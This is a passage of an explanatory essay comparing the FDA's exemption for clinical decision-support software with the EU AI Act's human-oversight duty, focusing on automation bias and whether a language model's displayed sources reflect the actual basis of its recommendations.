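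The exemption doesn't cover software that gives recommendations to patients, or software that analyses a patient's record to detect sepsis and raise an alarm, so both remain devices. The FDA generally expects exempt software to offer options rather than a single directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. This is sensible for the patient with the mechanical valve, because adding DOACs just to offer a choice would make the answer more dangerous.

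### What the FDA asks developers to show

The FDA makes detailed recommendations on how to meet the fourth condition, though developers may use other approaches. It asks for:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs about the patient, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical validation
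- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the record

It also asks developers to identify sources, such as a guideline with its date or version, and to put the most important information first so that the doctor isn't overloaded. In one of its examples, software for kidney failure describes how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and reports any missing information.

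This would protect the patient with the valve much better than a link or a short quotation. A tool that followed the example would have to compare "atrial fibrillation, mechanical valve" with the criteria for a DOAC. The doctor might still miss an exclusion that appears only in another document, but the FDA also wants a tool's recommendations to be based on inputs that don't omit material information. However, the FDA's guidance is not legally binding.

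The FDA takes automation bias seriously, at least in principle, and describes errors of both commission and omission. It considers the software's level of automation and the urgency of the decision when judging whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails this fourth condition because the doctor is unlikely to have enough time for that review. The previous guidance considered urgency under the third condition.

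The agency cites thin evidence on automation bias, a single paper from a 2004 aerospace conference about decisions made under time pressure. In the more recent experiments, physicians followed wrong advice even when there was no emergency. The patient with the valve may not need an anticoagulant within minutes, but Ahmed and colleagues estimate that checking a typical answer can take longer than the whole consultation.

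### The European duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and doesn't exempt software on the grounds that a professional can review it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text of this duty, requires that those responsible for oversight be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, among other things.

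Most AI medical devices will fall under this duty. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a device counts as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most AI devices, including decision-support software. The duty may not apply to some lower-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. It also may not apply to a reference tool that isn't legally a medical device, unless another part of the Act covers the tool.

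The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said compliance was harder than expected because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess products were behind schedule. Systems already on the market by the new date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

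The details could change again before 2028. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, and was disappointed when lawmakers kept both sets of rules. The Commission can now limit duties that device law already covers equally well. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission has also proposed revising device law so that the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

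The 2026 regulation also weakened the duty to train staff. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to take measures to support its development. This spares small organisations some work, but makes it less safe to assume that the person overseeing a system has learned how.

Qazi and colleagues' first trial suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Article 14 opens with a more demanding requirement, that people can oversee the system effectively. A regulator could reasonably read this as requiring evidence that clinicians catch the system's errors, although the article doesn't specify such a test.

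### If the displayed basis is not the actual one

Whether a tool meets the US condition depends on what "the basis" of a recommendation means. If it means a good argument for the recommendation, a tool that answers "warfarin" from memory and then finds the US sentence on mechanical valves would meet the condition, because the doctor can check the sentence against the patient and reach her own judgement. If it means whatever the software used to produce the recommendation, a citation added afterwards would not meet the condition, however well it supports the answer.

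The FDA's recommendations are closer to the second reading, since they refer to the inputs used to generate a recommendation, the studies relied upon and how the logic was applied to the patient. For software that applies written rules, the two readings give the same result. The developer can display a rule such as "mechanical valve: recommend warfarin", which is both the argument for the recommendation and its cause. With a language model, the developer can accurately list the passages that the search retrieved, but the list doesn't show which of them influenced the answer.

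If a doctor checks the model's argument about a single patient herself and it is sound, that serves the purpose of the law, even if the model didn't use the argument to reach its answer. But a hospital can't infer from the argument that the tool will follow the next edition of the guideline.

Developers could address this within the FDA's existing recommendations, which include a plain-language account of validation. In that account, they could report how often the tool's answers change when they alter the deciding fact in the retrieved passages. A hospital could use this to estimate how far the tool depends on its sources.

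### If displaying the basis lowers scrutiny

A more serious possibility is that displaying sources makes doctors check less, in which case the exemption would encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. Adams and colleagues measured a rise in trust, but neither that result nor the CORA study establishes that sources have this effect on clinicians' decisions. In the Theta experiment, sources made members of the public agree with wrong answers less often.

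The evidence therefore justifies testing whether the US condition works for each product, but not hiding sources or abandoning the condition. The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet it. Such a test should include wrong recommendations accompanied by the kinds of source the tool would display, especially genuine passages that don't apply to the patient. It should also include a group that sees no sources, and measure both RAIR and RSR. Asking participants whether they could find and understand the sources would not be enough, because a doctor can find and understand recommendation 1.6.3 and still prescribe the wrong drug.
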